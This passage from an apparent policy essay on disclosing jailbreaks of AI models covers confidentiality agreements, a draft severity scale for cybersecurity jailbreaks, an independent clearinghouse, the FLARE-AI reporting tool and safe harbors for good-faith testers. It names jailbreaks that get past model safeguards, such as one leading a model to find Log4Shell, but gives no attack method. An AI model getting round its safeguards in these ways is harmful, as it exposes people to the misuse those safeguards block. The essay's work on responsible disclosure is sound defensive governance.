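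If permission to publish comes late, other researchers may also be unable to replicate the finding. OpenAI's biology bounty covered GPT-5.5 for about three months before it switched to GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 may no longer be available by the time a participant is allowed to describe a flaw in it.

Developers could allow some independent checking while still keeping some details secret. An independent laboratory could sign the same NDA, repeat the attack before and after the fix, and publish only whether the flaw was real and whether the fix worked. The NDA would have to guarantee the laboratory's right to publish both results, even if they were unfavorable to the developer.

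### Limits on secrecy and a common severity scale

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers be free to describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or a reasonable period has passed. Before then, researchers could tell governments and other developers whose models have the same flaw.

A general description of the attack would tell the public that a safeguard had failed, but it wouldn't let anyone repeat the attack, so qualified replicators would still need to receive the full method in confidence. Once every affected hosted model has a lasting fix, authors could publish more detail, unless the method also works on open-weight models.

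Companies can loosen such terms. In May 2026 Anthropic changed the rules for Project Glasswing, which had required members to keep what they learned inside the program. Quartz (2026) reported that members could now share findings with regulators, software maintainers and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards. Those findings concern flaws in software rather than in Anthropic's own safeguards, so publishing them posed less risk to the company.

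Another proposal is for developers to grade jailbreaks on one public scale. At present each company grades reports itself, often by unpublished rules. With its Glasswing partners, Anthropic has drafted a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the last. Graders add up scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
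- How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work for?
- How little effort does it take to turn the method into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker get hold of the method?

A jailbreak that scores zero on the first question is rated informational regardless of its other scores. Graders can raise the total for reasons such as the lack of a quick fix, but they can't lower it.

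The first question measures uplift, and its answer changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero. Confidentiality agreements could therefore require the company to regrade each jailbreak every few months and release the details once the score is low enough.

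On the fourth question, a public method gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. This is a reasonable measure of immediate danger, but it lowers the grade because the reporter was careful. A company might then delay the fix, even though somebody else could soon find the method. Graders could avoid this by also recording the score the method would get if it became public, and using that score to decide how fast to act.

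Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the draft and want similar scales for other dangers. They would also let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and it would include those decisions in its published statistics. A pattern of low grades would then be visible without revealing any jailbreak.

### One report for every affected company

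*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) described the reporting of AI harms as largely ad hoc and proposed adapting the software disclosure process to AI. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors, argued for shared infrastructure, including coordination centers for flaws that affect many developers at once.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse. It would check reporters' identities, grade their jailbreaks, notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the reporters publish, pay them from a fund that the developers finance, and release statistics on how long each fix took.

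Such a body could solve the problem that arises when a researcher is allowed to speak to only one developer. It would also hold a valuable collection of working jailbreaks, so it would need strong security. The companies whose flaws it grades would fund it, which could weaken its independence unless they committed the money in advance. Identity checks would deter some people who publish jailbreaks under pseudonyms.

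FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that researchers from several universities released in July 2026, could handle part of this reporting. Its designers first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws. Three let reporters stay anonymous, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Their forms had 7 to 53 fields. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that someone who wanted to warn a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling out forms.

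With FLARE-AI, a reporter fills out one form with six required fields and up to 30 in all. The reporter first says whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could misuse it, and the answers determine what comes next. The tool then produces a report in a standard format that other systems can read, and suggests recipients. The reporter chooses among them, or downloads the report and sends it by hand. By default, the tool doesn't store reports.

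Researchers could report a flaw to CERT/CC, whose staff can review the report, arrange disclosure among the affected companies and give the flaw a public identification number. That number would help replication because researchers could tell whether they were discussing the same flaw.

At launch, the tool was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. It would have saved Rivasseau some searching, but it can't make a company reply, and Google might still not have responded. The tool's designers warn that people could abuse the system for sending reports and that small developers may struggle to connect to it.

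### Protecting good-faith testers

Researchers may be afraid to report a jailbreak even when a company has a good channel for it. Looking for jailbreaks usually means asking for things that the company's usage policy forbids, so reporting one can mean admitting to a violation. Without a safe harbor, the company could then close the researcher's account or sue. A safe harbor is a promise, by a company or in law, not to punish people who test in good faith and follow stated rules.

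Software companies often make such promises. In July 2026, security agencies from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan published joint guidance on running disclosure programs. The guidance includes safe-harbor wording, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). But the promise may not protect people who test AI safeguards, because many companies exclude jailbreaks from the programs it covers.

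*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) called for stronger protection for independent researchers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, lists safe harbors for outside evaluators among the main ways to make AI companies more transparent.

It is hard to protect researchers without giving misusers an excuse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends targeted safe harbors that apply only to people who follow established best practices and that still leave someone liable for harm. For jailbreak research, the conditions could include reporting promptly, asking the model for no more dangerous detail than the test needs, and respecting a limited embargo. They shouldn't include permanent silence, because the safe harbor would then work like another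 NDA.

A company's promise also covers only that company, so a researcher whose jailbreak works on five developers' models would need five promises. This is a reason to put the protection into law or into the terms that every member of a clearinghouse accepts. No company can waive the criminal law. Possessing sexual images of children can be a crime even when a researcher keeps them only as evidence of a flaw, and synthetic images may count too. FLARE-AI therefore asks about such material at the start and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report.
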